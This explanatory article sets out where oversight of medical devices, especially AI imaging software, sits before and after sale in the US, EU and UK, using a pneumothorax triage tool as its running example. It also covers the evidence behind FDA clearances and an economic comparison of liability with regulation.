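# Upstream and Downstream Regulation of Medical Technology: Where Oversight Should Sit in the Product Lifecycle

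## What do upstream and downstream regulation of medical technology mean?

Medical device regulation governs which products companies may sell for diagnosing and treating people, and what companies must do once those products are in use. It covers tongue depressors, pacemakers, X-ray machines and a growing amount of software. Upstream regulation applies to a product's design, development and testing before it can legally be sold, and downstream regulation applies to its deployment and use afterwards. Regulators mostly call these two periods premarket and postmarket.

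The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all use both upstream and downstream regulation. How much to rely on each is disputed, and software has intensified the dispute because a program can change after a regulator has reviewed it, and the same version can perform differently in two hospitals.

### What makes a product a medical device

Whether a product counts as a medical device depends far more on its intended purpose than on its materials or mechanism. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers any instrument, machine, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body, so long as it does not work mainly by chemical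 action or metabolism, as a drug does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, has a similar definition. *Definition of medical devices*, a page from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, shows that the European definition also names software among the articles and includes prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes.

One function of a program can count as a medical device while another does not. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), an overview for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. The tool would probably not be subject to FDA oversight, but a function in the same product that suggested a diagnosis could count as a device. Congress also removed some software from the definition of a device in 2016, including certain programs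 that support a clinician's decision and let the clinician check the basis for each recommendation.

Software as a medical device is software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device. The term comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. Under IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), software that a physical device needs to do its medical job does not qualify. This excludes the code that runs a CT scanner, because the scanner does not work without it, as Stern (2022) points out in *The Regulation of Medical AI*. A program that analyses the scanner's images on an ordinary hospital server qualifies. European Commission guidance applies the same criteria whether the program runs on a phone, in the cloud or anywhere else.

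Much then depends on the intended use, which is the medical purpose, patients and users that the manufacturer states for the device. Regulators determine it from the specifications, instructions and other information that the manufacturer supplies. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) treats two identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different users or settings. A manufacturer therefore controls much of its own regulatory burden through what it chooses to claim. A hospital that runs an adults-only tool on children is using it outside the intended use that the regulator examined.

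### An example: software that flags a collapsed lung

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. In its worst form, tension pneumothorax, the trapped air squeezes the heart and can kill quickly. Suppose a company builds an AI tool that flags adults' chest X-rays that appear to show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist opens them first. The FDA clears it based on a test in which it reached 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

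Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of X-rays without one that it correctly doesn't flag. Suppose a trauma unit sends the tool 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 90 of those, but it also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so half of its flags are right. If a clinic sends it 1,000 X-rays, of which only 10 show a collapsed lung, it flags 9 of those and wrongly flags 99 others, so about one flag in twelve is right. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% in each place, but the clinic's radiologist sees 11 false alarms for every correct flag, while the trauma unit's radiologist sees one.

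One real product of this kind is Annalise Enterprise, which the FDA (2025) cleared to flag pneumothorax and four other findings. Software like this typically gives each X-ray a score and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. For pneumothorax, Annalise Enterprise had a sensitivity of 97.1% and a specificity of 88.2% at a threshold of 0.2, and 90.7% and 96.7% at 0.4. A company that reports only one of the two measures therefore gives little information about how well its software performs.

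The federal rule that defines these tools, as reproduced on the legal site FindLaw, describes software that does not mark a spot on the image or remove any case from the reading queue. Ordinary care remains the default for every patient. If the tool misses a collapsed lung, a radiologist should still find it, but later than if the tool had flagged it, and perhaps later than without the tool, because flagged X-rays are read first.

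### How risk sets the level of scrutiny

Regulators review high-risk devices, such as heart valves, more strictly than low-risk ones, such as bandages. The US has three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, which usually need 510(k) clearance, the route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. Class III covers life-sustaining and other high-risk products, most of which need premarket approval, the most demanding route. The EU has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) and classifies devices by their intended purpose. Fimea notes that software makers must do this assessment themselves, mainly under Rule 11.

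In 2014, IMDRF proposed a more explicit scheme for software, which has no legal force. It sorts software into four categories, IV being the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to the decision. Software for triage in a critical condition falls into category III, which would include the X-ray tool. The same tool would be in category IV if its manufacturer claimed that it diagnosed collapsed lungs, and in category II if it only supplied background information for the clinician.

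The FDA's treatment of triage tools looks milder, but the two schemes measure somewhat different things. The FDA first classified a triage tool in February 2018 and wrote such tools into its regulations as Class II devices (FDA, 2020). Tarver (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* that American classes reflect how much regulation it takes to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A tool for a deadly condition can therefore sit in the middle class if known controls seem sufficient. For triage tools they do, presumably in large part because a radiologist reads every image anyway. Much of medical AI is in a similar position. Many AI devices are in Class II, and Sandalow and colleagues count over 1,250 AI-enabled devices with US authorisation as of July 2025, 77% of them in radiology.

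### Who is involved

The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the device, even if other firms made some of its components. The manufacturer of Annalise Enterprise also trained its model. Increasingly, however, a manufacturer can build its product on another developer's foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. It is then legally responsible for a component that it did not make and may not be able to inspect. According to Sandalow and colleagues, advisers to the FDA said in November 2024 that manufacturers may struggle to disclose the training data behind a commercial model if its developer keeps that data secret.

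In the United States, the FDA itself usually checks a manufacturer's product. In the EU, a notified body checks most devices above the lowest class. Notified bodies are private organisations that EU states have designated to assess devices before sale. The UK has a national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and its own version of notified bodies, called approved bodies. UK rules remain similar to the EU's. Li, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the rules for Great Britain were still based on three older EU directives, while Northern Ireland followed current EU law.

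The deployer is the hospital, clinic or other organisation that uses the device. Its staff connect the software to local systems, and its clinicians act on the output or ignore it. Its patients are affected by the result, often without knowing that the software was involved. Intermediaries can have duties too. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes EU guidance that treats app platforms as economic operators with their own obligations.

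Device law has tended to concentrate responsibility on one party. Li and colleagues observe that the EU's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for compliance, whereas the AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it. They call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several parties the "many hands" problem. For example, if the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung because a hospital bought a new scanner, the model developer, the manufacturer and the hospital can each blame another.

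### The life of a device, from concept to withdrawal

At the concept stage, the manufacturer picks a clinical problem, in this case urgent X-rays waiting in a queue, and drafts an intended use. Designing an AI tool then involves gathering images, getting experts to label them and training a model. Annalise-AI used more than 750,000 chest X-ray studies. The model should then be tested on images that were not used to develop it. The company's main test had 3,252 cases from four US hospital networks. At least two radiologists judged what each image showed, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed.

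The regulator or notified body authorises the device if the evidence is satisfactory, but the manufacturer's obligations continue. In the letter that cleared Annalise Enterprise, the FDA reminds the company that it must still control changes to the design, correct faults, label the product truthfully and report adverse events, meaning injuries, deaths and certain malfunctions connected with the device.

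At deployment, a hospital installs the tool and clinicians begin to see its flags. Updates start soon after, sometimes before most customers have installed the first version. IMDRF's 2014 framework covers changes that fix known faults, correct hidden ones before they cause problems, improve performance or keep the software working as its surroundings change. Developers repeat some of the design and testing for every update. Whether an update also goes back to the regulator depends on how much it changes and whether the regulator has already approved a plan for such changes.

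The last stage is withdrawal. A manufacturer may retire the product, a hospital may stop using it, or a regulator may require its removal through a recall or a ban. Software can be hard to withdraw completely. IMDRF notes that the user often has to install an update and that copies can spread beyond the manufacturer's control, so a faulty version may keep running in a hospital that never replaced it.

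Updates keep sending a product back to earlier stages, so regulators increasingly speak of a total product lifecycle approach, meaning oversight planned as one process from design through use to withdrawal.

### Two distinctions that the words run together

Writers use "upstream" and "downstream" in two senses. One is about time, and Li and colleagues adopt it when they define the words as pre-market and post-market. The other is about position in a supply chain, where builders are upstream and users downstream. Li and colleagues shift to this sense when they ask what happens to clean datasets in "downstream applications". The senses often coincide, since building mostly comes before selling and using mostly comes after. But the timing of a rule doesn't determine whom it binds, so a post-market rule can still bind builders.

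| | Before the product may be sold | After the product may be sold |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule binds those who build** | The manufacturer of the X-ray tool must obtain 510(k) clearance | The manufacturer must monitor the tool and report adverse events |
| **Rule binds those who use** | A hospital that tries an unauthorised version on patients needs an ethics board's approval for the study | A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries; it may also test the tool on its own X-rays before switching it on |

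The milestones in the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States* show that American law has rules in every cell. The 1976 statute created the main routes to market, a pathway for studying experimental devices in patients, and reporting duties for manufacturers. Congress extended reporting duties to hospitals and nursing homes in 1990. In 1992, it required every mammography facility to hold federal certification and pass annual inspections, so the law now regulated the facilities using the machines as well as the machines themselves.

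A simple picture of upstream builders and downstream users leaves out the top right and bottom left cells. Manufacturers have a postmarket duty to monitor their devices, and premarket clinical studies place duties on hospitals and expose patients to a device before anyone may sell it.

A hospital's local test of a tool is legally postmarket, because the tool is already on sale. But the test takes place before the hospital uses the tool on its own patients, so a failed test protects them just as a refused clearance would have. Each new hospital can test the product at this same point, even though it entered the market earlier.

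A proposal to "move regulation downstream" could mean that manufacturers must monitor their products for longer, or that hospitals must do checks that regulators used to do. These policies have different costs, and a small hospital would prefer the first. It is clearer to use "upstream" and "downstream" only for when a rule applies, and to name the party it binds.

### Rules written for physical products

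Modern device law dates from the US Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Federal law had banned adulterated and misbranded devices since 1938, but there was no general system for reviewing them before sale. Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel in the early 1970s, recounts the history in the Institute of Medicine's *Legislative History of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976* (2010). A 1962 bill would have put devices through essentially the same process as new drugs. In response to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress passed only the drug legislation. It promised to deal with devices the following year but did not do so until 1976.

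Meanwhile, a government committee under Theodore Cooper, a heart specialist, had recommended in 1970 that devices have their own regulatory system with three classes, partly because devices, unlike drugs, are continually modified. Concern over harm from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive implant for the womb, then spurred Congress on, according to Tarver. From the start, the resulting law covered devices both before and after they went on sale. Its upstream half was in one respect weaker than it now looks, because 510(k) began as a reporting duty. Until 1990, Hutt recalls, a manufacturer sent the FDA its report and put the product on sale.

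The drafters, then, expected devices to change, but at the pace of engineering. Stern notes that the 1976 law had no provisions for software and that, read strictly, it required manufacturers to make a new submission even for an update that made a diagnosis more accurate. The FDA began to adapt in 1987 with a draft policy, which *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) describes from the industry's side. The policy exempted software from premarket notification if a competent human could intervene between the output and the patient. That idea is still recognisable in how triage tools are regulated.

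Software strains the older model in a few ways. It can be copied instantly, so a defect in the X-ray tool's code is present in every hospital running that version, whereas a manufacturing defect in a pacemaker may affect one batch. Software also changes often, and Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, compares regulating it to aiming at a moving target. Inspection also reveals less about software than about a physical device. Li and colleagues contrast mechanical tests on a discrete object with the difficulty of testing an algorithm, and add that bias from unrepresentative training data can cause harm that is visible only across a whole population.

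A tool's performance can also depend on where it is used. The manufacturer Milvue trained SmartChest, another pneumothorax tool, on 9,560 images from four French institutions. For FDA clearance, which it received in May 2024, the company tested the tool's detection of pneumothorax on 300 X-rays of American patients, 251 from urban sites and 49 from rural ones. Sensitivity was 92.7% and specificity was 97.3%. These are good results, but they describe the hospitals that supplied the X-rays. A hospital with older scanners or sicker patients would have to check how well the tool works there.

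## What is checked before a medical software product is sold?

Before a company may sell the X-ray tool, it must follow rules about how it designs and builds software, which apply long before it has a product to show. A regulator or notified body then reviews the tool before it goes on sale.

### Rules for the manufacturer

A quality management system is the set of written procedures by which a company decides what to build, checks what it has built, handles complaints and corrects mistakes. American device makers have had to meet quality rules since 1978. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), Congress authorised the agency in 1990 to add design controls, which took effect in June 1997. These controls matter particularly for software because programs are easy to copy perfectly, so most of their faults come from their design.

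For the X-ray tool, the company starts by writing down what radiologists need, such as seeing a probable collapsed lung sooner. It turns those needs into testable requirements, perhaps 90% sensitivity in adults and a result within a minute of the image arriving. Engineers check that the software meets those requirements (verification) and that it does what its users need (validation). A tool can pass verification and fail validation, for example if it flags the right X-rays within a minute but displays the flags in a window that radiologists rarely open.

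These design rules cover every Class II and Class III device, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. They also cover any Class I device automated with software, but most other Class I devices are exempt.

Manufacturers manage risk while they design the product. The usual standard is ISO 14971, under which a manufacturer lists the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, reduces the risks and judges whether those that remain are acceptable. One hazard of the X-ray tool is that it could miss a collapsed lung, leaving that X-ray to wait behind flagged ones. The company might respond by limiting how long any unflagged X-ray can wait.

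This is harder for machine learning, because manufacturers have less experience of how such products fail. *AI in imaging*, a survey of the rules for imaging software, describes a supplement to ISO 14971 that warns of systems that learn incorrectly and of errors that reach many patients at once. The survey also notes a principle that developers should test on independent data. The alternative, cross-validation, repeatedly splits one dataset into training and testing portions, so it can miss a quirk shared by the whole dataset.

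Another standard, IEC 62304, sets out tasks for planning, coding, testing and maintaining medical software, with more work required where a failure could do more harm. Manufacturers must also keep track of components they did not write, such as a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that DeepHealth obtained 510(k) clearance in September 2026 for a chest X-ray tool built on a foundation model, so such products already go through the ordinary route.

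On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality requirements with ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. A company selling in several countries can now work mainly from one set of requirements. The agency considers the old and new rules substantially similar, but the new ones specifically require risk management. The FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that its investigators may now also read a manufacturer's internal audits, management reviews and supplier audits, which the old rules shielded from inspection. A certificate of compliance with ISO 13485 does not exempt a company from inspection.

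A company could follow all of these procedural rules and still make a poor product, for example by training its model on X-rays from unusually young, healthy patients. The FDA normally inspects a factory or software team before premarket approval but not before 510(k) clearance, for which it relies mainly on documents. Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer submits a basic or a fuller set of software documents, depending on the device's risk, and must justify its choice (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA revamps device software premarket submissions guidance*).

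### Review of the product in the United States

The X-ray tool would go through 510(k), which requires it to be substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the predicate must be a device that does not need premarket approval. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

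For a triage tool, the company must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of Class II device. Under the version on FindLaw, the company must report the algorithm's accuracy, the characteristics of the test data and the effectiveness of triage, such as whether clinicians reach urgent images sooner. It must also state the statistical uncertainty of its results and break them down by factors such as stage of disease and imaging equipment.

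That last requirement is important because test sets are often small. If the test includes 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs and the tool finds 90, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. If 20 of those X-rays came from portable machines and the tool found 18, the range for portable machines is about 70% to 97%. A test that is large enough to support the main claim can therefore be too small to give a reliable estimate for any one group of patients or scanners.

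The first product of a new type has no predicate. Its maker can use the De Novo route, which means asking the FDA to create a low-risk or moderate-risk class for the product and showing that general rules and special controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. The triage class that FDA (2020) wrote into regulation began with a De Novo request from Viz.ai, whose software is for spotting suspected strokes on CT scans. Other manufacturers could then use 510(k), but they must meet the same special controls, so a De Novo decision also sets the evidence standard for later products of the same type.

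Premarket approval is for Class III devices. The manufacturer must prove safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own device, usually including clinical studies, and cannot rely on similarity to another product. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Only 3 went through premarket approval, while 668 went through 510(k) and 20 through De Novo.

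A common criticism of 510(k) is that weak evidence can pass down a chain of predicates, each resembling the last. Lin and colleagues add that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without AI. Special controls limit the problem for triage tools because each new tool needs test results. Other types of device can reach the market with less evidence. In the review *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of applications reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to the predicate. Another 68.6% reported an analysis of existing patient data, and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial.

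### Review of the product in Europe

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is Class I.

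Read literally, the rule could put the X-ray tool in Class III, since a patient can die of an untreated tension pneumothorax. But European guidance also considers how much the software contributes to the decision, which would probably put a triage tool in Class IIb. The company needs a notified body in either class, whereas under the directives that the regulation replaced, a lot of diagnostic software was in Class I and no outside body checked it.

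The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical documentation, which covers design, risk management and testing. It reads this documentation for every Class III device but only for a sample of a manufacturer's Class IIa and IIb devices. It also assesses the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers evidence that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For software, the manufacturer must show that the output corresponds to a real clinical condition, that the program computes it reliably, and that the result is accurate in the intended patients. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the manufacturer can apply the CE mark and sell the device across the EU.

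The manufacturer doesn't have to find a predicate or, for most software, run a new clinical trial. It can rely on existing images and published studies if it can justify that choice. Under the regulation, the manufacturer and its notified body settle case by case what clinical evidence is "sufficient", so two notified bodies could reasonably ask for different evidence.

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | What it can usually do without |
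|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate, plus any tests in the special controls | A prospective trial, or proof that patients do better |
| De Novo | That general and special controls make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | A predicate |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, from evidence about the device itself | A comparison with a device already on sale |
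| EU notified body | A sound quality system, technical documentation and a clinical evaluation | A predicate, and for most software a new trial |

European decisions are also harder to study from outside. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, whereas the EU requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices. Nearly all measurements of the evidence behind medical AI therefore come from the United States.

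### An attempt to vet the developer instead

Product review is slow for software that changes every few weeks. In July 2017, the FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot to test whether it could examine a developer thoroughly and then require less information about each of the developer's products. The FDA planned an "excellence appraisal" of the company's methods and culture, a shorter review of each product, and continued monitoring of how the product performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Samsung.

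The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes how the agency tested the plan. Staff first tried replacing some of the software documents in submissions they had already reviewed with an appraisal of the company. Brief summaries worked worst because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal done. Reviewers needed either a simple statement that the company was precertified or the full report. The agency then set out to compare ordinary De Novo reviews of new products with mock applications in the new format. The ordinary review still decided whether the product could be sold.

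The comparison made little progress. The pilot had only nine companies because federal law restricts an agency from collecting identical information from ten or more parties without special approval. The FDA could formally use the new approach only in De Novo applications, and the nine companies had few suitable devices. Any special controls that came out of the pilot would also have applied to all later manufacturers of equivalent devices, including companies that had never joined. The agency could not make participants provide information that the law did not already require. They volunteered information in many forms, leaving the FDA with 250 different indicators and metrics. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision.

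In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was impractical under existing law. It also concluded that appraising a company could not replace reviewing the clinical performance and cybersecurity of individual products for all moderate-risk devices, a problem that new legislation would not remove. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A company's habits are much better evidence of whether it fixes bugs promptly than of whether a particular model recognises a collapsed lung.

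Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, had told the FDA for years that it lacked the authority for Pre-Cert. In *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022), he also blames the industry for encouraging the agency. The article adds that the scheme would have favoured established firms, because a start-up has no record to appraise. The pilot did not settle whether well-run developers make safer software, and it could hardly have done so with so few devices.

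In October 2025, Harrison.ai, the Australian group behind Annalise Enterprise, revived the idea in a narrower form. It petitioned the FDA to let manufacturers skip 510(k) review for certain radiology software if they already held a clearance for a similar type and met conditions on training, transparency and monitoring. One earlier clearance for a triage tool would have been enough to sell another for a different condition. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's case for the change, cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there.

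On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's main point, that one clearance does not show a manufacturer can do the same work for another disease, where the right data, the expert standard and the clinical workflow may all differ. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a faulty tool. When a tool flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, the radiologist often can't tell whether the tool is right until the patient has a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that the agency cited the limits of monitoring after sale.

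The refusal also included an FDA analysis of all the applications it had eventually cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. The FDA had put every one of them on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. A hold is a demand for more information and doesn't mean that a device was dangerous. Still, experienced companies repeatedly submitted tests that the FDA did not accept, which is a good reason to doubt that a previous clearance can replace a review.

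Harrison.ai's figures do not show that review keeps AI out of American radiology. Carey reports at least 255 radiology AI clearances in 2025 alone, and a hospital may also decide against a tool because it costs too much or works poorly with its systems.

### What review has established in practice

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to trace the clinical evidence behind authorised AI devices, covering all 1,357 that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They extracted clinical trial registration numbers from the agency's 510(k) summaries, checked the matches by hand and looked for papers linked to those numbers. They also searched the PubMed database for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

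Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a link to a trial registered as prospective, meaning it was planned before the data were collected. Twelve of these had results posted on the trial register, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. For three devices, the study's main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. For most of the rest, it was diagnostic accuracy. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three trials. Only nine of the 34 trials enrolled more than 500 people, and only nine reported results by subgroup.

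The figure of 34 is best read as the number of devices with a registered trial that an outsider can trace. The number that someone has tested prospectively is certainly larger. The search depended on a registration number appearing in FDA paperwork, so it could miss unregistered studies, private company studies and trials that began after clearance. Other counts are much higher. MedTech Dive reported on a 2024 study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues that found prospective validation for 148 devices, 22 of them in randomised trials. Lin and colleagues matched 272 of their 691 devices to at least one peer-reviewed paper. Abulibdeh and colleagues also list four of their 34 trials as retrospective.

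The finding that almost no devices had reported patient outcomes is more believable, because Lin and colleagues also found only three devices whose FDA summaries reported them. Those summaries would miss later trials too, so three is probably an undercount in both studies. But the true number would have to be more than a hundred times higher for even a quarter of devices to have such evidence.

510(k) clearance does not legally require proof that patients do better, so the figures are not evidence that the FDA failed to apply its own standard. Such proof would be hard to get for the X-ray tool. Most collapsed lungs are not fatal, and radiologists would find most of them without the tool, only later. A trial would need a very large number of patients to detect a change in deaths, and the company might have replaced the software before the trial finished. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge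 the problem of obsolete versions. They add that investors reward clearance and that insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not anyone has shown a benefit. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so AI devices may be no worse than the rest of the industry's products.

These critics would require testing on diverse existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and a trial measuring patient outcomes in at least 2,000 people afterwards. Even they would therefore let a device be sold before anyone knew whether it improved health.

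Lin and colleagues examined what the public can learn from the FDA's summaries. Of the 691 summaries, 323 (46.7%) did not state the study design and 368 (53.3%) did not give a sample size. The median reported sample size was 300. Only 24% reported sensitivity and 22% specificity. Most gave no demographic information about the people in the study (95.5%) and no assessment of bias between groups (91.3%). Six devices had data from a randomised trial.

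Reporting of bias assessments has improved, from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared since, but reporting of safety assessments has fallen from 36.8% to 13.4%. The manufacturer may have given the FDA more evidence than the summary includes, and the agency's holds suggest that reviewers do press for performance data. However, a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool can't see the confidential file. If the summary leaves out the sample size, the hospital has to ask the manufacturer or decide without it.

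Clinical evidence at the start is associated with a lower recall rate for AI medical devices. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices with a clinical performance study, compared with 7.8% of the 218 without one and 7.2% of the 180 for which the information was missing.

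Much of this difference may come from the kinds of device involved rather than from testing. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. The plausible ranges around the two estimates overlap almost entirely. Only 43 devices were recalled, too few to separate the effect of clinical evidence from that of other factors.

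### Software that nobody reviews

These checks don't apply if the software isn't legally a device or if the regulator has chosen not to enforce the rules. In January 2026, the FDA expanded both exceptions with new guidance on clinical decision support (software that helps clinicians choose what to do) and general wellness products. *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the changes.

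Decision-support software must meet four criteria to fall outside device law. It must not analyse medical images, so the X-ray tool remains a device however modest the claims made for it. It must also support a clinician's decision and not issue a directive. The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as failing this test. It now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. For example, a program that reads a patient's records and recommends one antibiotic may now reach hospitals without FDA review if that is the only suitable drug.

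The agency also dropped two considerations from this part of its guidance: whether the clinician has to act quickly, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought. Both affect whether a human will catch the software's mistakes, and the expectation that a human will catch them is the main justification for not regulating this software.

Whether a wellness product is regulated as a medical device depends on what the manufacturer claims it does. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can fall outside device rules if the company sells it for fitness and avoids any reference to disease, but the same sensor becomes a device if the company offers it for managing hypertension. Someone with high blood pressure could easily rely on the fitness version anyway.

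AI note-taking tools, often called scribes, are harder to classify because many now summarise as well as transcribe. Transcription alone probably falls outside US device law, but a summary can leave out an allergy or record a symptom that the patient never mentioned. NHS England took a stricter view in its 2025 guidance, which advised that generating summaries would probably make a scribe a medical device, whereas simple transcription would not.

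Even then, a scribe may go on sale in Britain without outside review. The manufacturer of a low-risk Class I device in the UK assesses its own product, declares that it complies with the law and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, without an approved body examining it first. British rules have kept the older European classification, so this has also applied to some software that would need review by a notified body in the EU under Rule 11. The registration shows a hospital who is legally responsible for the product, but not that anyone other than the manufacturer has tested it.

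## Why check a product before patients are exposed to it?

The case for upstream regulation starts from doubts that the threat of lawsuits would be enough to make companies test their products properly. Britain lets the makers of some medical software certify their own products. A government could extend that arrangement to all medical software and rely on injured patients suing to give companies a reason to test.

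### Why not leave it to the courts?

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or regulation control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, models how much a company will spend on safety. If it spends *x*, an accident that does harm *h* has probability *p(x)*. The best *x* for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But a company that cares only about lawsuits minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the company's total assets, the most it can lose. If a flaw could do $10 million of harm, and the company has $2 million and a one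 in ten chance of being sued, it will take only as much care as if the harm were $200,000.

Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

Companies usually know more about their products' risks than regulators do, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. The manufacturer of the X-ray tool chose the training images and has seen which cases the tool gets wrong, so it is in the best position to decide where to spend money on safety. But a regulator that has read dozens of applications for similar tools may know of a common failure that a new company has never seen. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that a regulator with such knowledge can correct for companies that underestimate the risk.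 The FDA's reply to Harrison.ai suggests that this happens in practice, because even experienced companies had submitted performance tests that the agency would not accept.

Small companies may be unable to pay for the harm their products cause, which is a reason to regulate them. Privately held firms made about 61% of the 303 AI devices that Stern identified among 510(k) clearances from 2010 to 2022. Some private firms are large, but a start-up could easily be unable to pay if the same flaw injured patients in many hospitals. Insurance would help those patients, but it would also reduce the company's incentive to be careful unless the insurer checked the product and set the premium accordingly.

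Lawsuits are also unlikely. If the tool fails to flag a collapsed lung, the patient may not know that the hospital used software. Because a radiologist eventually read the image, the patient would have to prove that the tool delayed the reading and that an earlier one would have changed the outcome. Babic (2024), in *Comment on “The Regulation of Medical AI”*, adds that mistakes by such tools rarely look like defects. A heart pump that stops has obviously failed, but an imaging tool may only give a probability, which a radiologist weighs with their own opinion. It is therefore hard to point to a malfunction unless the software crashes.

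The apparently good safety record of AI devices is hard to interpret. Of the 126 AI devices in Stern's data that the FDA cleared by 2020, 7.1% had an adverse event report within two years, compared with 15.9% of all devices. Recalls were about equally common (4.0% of AI devices and 4.4% of all devices), although only five AI devices were recalled. Babic points out that the data cannot distinguish events that never happened from events that nobody reported.

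Administrative cost is the other factor that favours lawsuits. Nobody pays for a trial until someone is hurt, whereas a regulator also spends money reviewing harmless products. This is a good reason not to review tongue depressors, but a weaker reason not to review software whose mistakes would rarely reach a court, because much of the money saved would come from doing nothing about the harm.

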